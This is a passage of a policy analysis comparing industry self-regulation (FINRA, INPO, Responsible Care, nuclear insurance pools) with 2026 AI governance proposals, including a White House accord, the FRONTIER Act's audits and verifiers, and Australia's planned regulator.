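Even with these powers, FINRA's discipline has limited effects. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The records are public, so disclosure alone didn't deter every employer or customer.

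Courts may also limit a private body's powers. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that wants similar powers over its members' business will probably need a government agency that can overrule it.

### What a voluntary AI body would lack

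| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | FINRA | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out and keep operating? | Yes | Not in practice | Generally not | Yes |
| Who checks the members? | The members themselves | Inspectors, including other operators' staff | FINRA's staff | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing specified | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and trouble with the regulator | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Nothing specified |
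| Which agency backs the body? | None | NRC | SEC | None with a stated power to enforce it |

SAFA's planners haven't set out its sanctions, so its enforcement could be anywhere from as weak as Responsible Care's to as strong as INPO's. Without a law, though, it couldn't stop former members from selling their models. It would also have no government agency to approve its rules. FINRA's rules do get such approval, which reassures outsiders and gives FINRA considerable protection from antitrust suits.

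A voluntary body can still copy several features immediately. It can give the public a majority on its board, reserve seats for small developers and show every chief executive all the members' ratings. Sharing the ratings is inexpensive, and INPO's experience suggests that executives care about looking bad to their peers. But AI executives may find a rival's poor rating useful as well as embarrassing for the industry, so an antitrust lawyer should attend the meeting where ratings are shared, and members should be barred from using them in sales.

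### The White House accord

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* of 29 September 2026 takes its name from the term that President Trump told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of controls that each company should set up:

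1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
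4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The layers resemble how banks divide responsibility for risk. Their weakness is that every layer depends on the company, which designs the controls, employs the team and chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

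The accord carries no penalties, and Hindustan Times describes it as not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that nothing released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

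The first deadlines resulted from a meeting between the task force and the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. The last column shows what the published commitments leave open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a launch |
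| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and what it may publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon all the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is complying | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

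Dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor can start a month before the minimum standards are set, so it may at first have nothing definite to audit against. The last commitment is also softer than the others, because the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by its deadline (CNA, 2026).

Supporters see the accord as a quick way to establish what people can expect from developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of standards under which industry leaders would provide oversight and transparency. Trump argued that the companies' own survival is at stake and that they will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern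 California, told AP that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

Trump's argument would be stronger if the companies could see one another's audits, which they haven't promised to share. It also assumes that a company suffers most of the harm it causes. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that members may take more care to prevent accidents at their own sites than to limit pollution that drifts elsewhere.

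Critics include Robin Jia and Alex Pascal, who have doubts about self-policing. Some experts also objected to the vague, broad language, AP reports. This may be the more practical complaint, because an auditor can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to have "robust" controls until someone defines "robust". Even Amodei, who signed, said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

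The accord has some legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which could include a developer that advertises an independent audit and doesn't commission one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force. Shareholders of a listed company might sue over a false statement about its controls. Both kinds of action work best against specific claims, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

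The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023, and notes that models have since become much more powerful. The law firm says the task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the count runs from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027, just after the last of the companies' deadlines. Clayton could use it to say which companies met their commitments.

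### Companies outside the agreement

Microsoft, Amazon, the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir sent people to the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Many more companies did not attend. Crowell & Moring points out that the accord is meant to cover companies "deploying" frontier models as well as the far smaller group training them. A hospital or bank that builds an agent on someone else's model can give it access to sensitive systems that the developer never tested.

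Non-members can undercut a standard by launching sooner, and an accident at one of them can damage trust in the whole industry. Expelling a careless member may therefore make things worse, because the body would stop inspecting the company while its models stayed on the market.

An evaluation body can sometimes test a non-member's model without the company's permission. It can download an open-weight model and run the same tasks on it, or buy ordinary access to a commercial model if the terms of service allow this. It would learn less than it does about members' models, and nothing about what the company uses only internally, but a company could no longer be sure of avoiding published results by leaving. The body should test departing members and long-standing outsiders under the same published rule, so that the tests don't look like retaliation.

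Customers can put more pressure on a developer that hasn't joined than its rivals can. If government departments and large banks required a recent test report before buying a model, a developer that sells to them would have a reason to take part. The requirement wouldn't affect a company that gives its model away. Buyers would also have to accept equivalent reports from other testers, or the requirement could shut out competitors.

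### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American plan to put law behind private checking is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies:

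| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a risk framework, follow it and undergo an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

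An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, which a company with a weak framework could easily do. A verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition leaves a lot to the verifier's judgment, and a very useful model could pass while carrying a risk that many people would reject.

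The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), has stricter rules on auditors than the accord does. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the necessary records, staff and systems, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and explain the redactions.

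Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, which is less than 1 per cent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The bigger threat is an emergency order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to criminal charges.

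Private standards would gain some legal weight too, because each large developer's framework has to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, among other things. If most developers adopted a testing standard from SAFA or the FMF, a company that ignored it might have to explain why to an auditor. Membership would then be more valuable, and it would matter more who writes the standard.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. A test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless a year later. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is inadequate. But Fathom wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. CBS News'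 *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews.

Because developers would choose their own verifiers, a verifier known for strictness might lose business, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have feared. Supporters of competition between verifiers tend to play down this risk. The bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on the verifiers' independence, but assigning verifiers to companies would address the problem more directly.

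The threshold is another weakness. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build dangerous models with less computing power, yet the summary mentions only the authority to raise the threshold, not lower it. A body that tests for dangerous capabilities could cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

By the beginning of December, the bill was still far from becoming law. It went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. The original would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits, while the revision would let stricter state laws stand. The revision's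 full text hadn't appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which probably improves the bill's chances there, but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and could veto it. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one.

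### Australia's planned regulator

Australia intends to give a new regulator the power to enforce safety duties on any frontier developer that operates there. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties, which would require companies to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards.

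This would close one of the largest gaps in a voluntary body, because a company couldn't avoid evaluation by refusing to join. A shared body could also offer its tests to the regulator as one way to meet the duty. But the 10 November announcement didn't include draft legislation, a starting date or the size of the "significant penalties". The government also hasn't decided whether directors could be personally liable.

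A parliamentary committee had recommended limits on how the government can use what companies voluntarily disclose about an incident. The announcement didn't mention these limits, though the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar. Such limits matter for a shared body too, because too little protection discourages reports, while complete immunity lets a careless company admit a fault and continue as before. A sensible compromise would protect the report itself but let investigators collect the same facts from other sources. A company that concealed or repeated the fault would lose the protection.

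### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make it expensive for developers to ignore a test result, even without fines. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and to pay damages that reflect the larger disasters they risked. Insurers would want to see the tests and could charge more to cover a model that failed them.

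Nuclear power again offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, American reactor operators must buy private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a direct financial stake in how the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to demand strict tests of one another rather than quietly agree to lenient ones.

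The scheme has two drawbacks. The same law limits the operators' total liability, so the public bears part of the risk of the worst accidents. Insurers also price risk from past losses, and AI has caused few catastrophic ones. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. If insurers won't offer enough cover, compulsory insurance becomes either a ban or a demand for a government guarantee.

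Compulsory insurance had made less progress than the other proposals by December 2026. Neither Trahan's summary of the original FRONTIER Act nor Australia's six duties include an insurance requirement. A shared body could start by requiring members to carry a modest policy, perhaps $100 million of cover for damage to third parties, and letting the insurer read members' full test reports. A chief financial officer would find it hard to overlook a quote that doubled after a failed test. If the insurer refused to quote at all, the other members would learn that it considered the developer too risky to cover.
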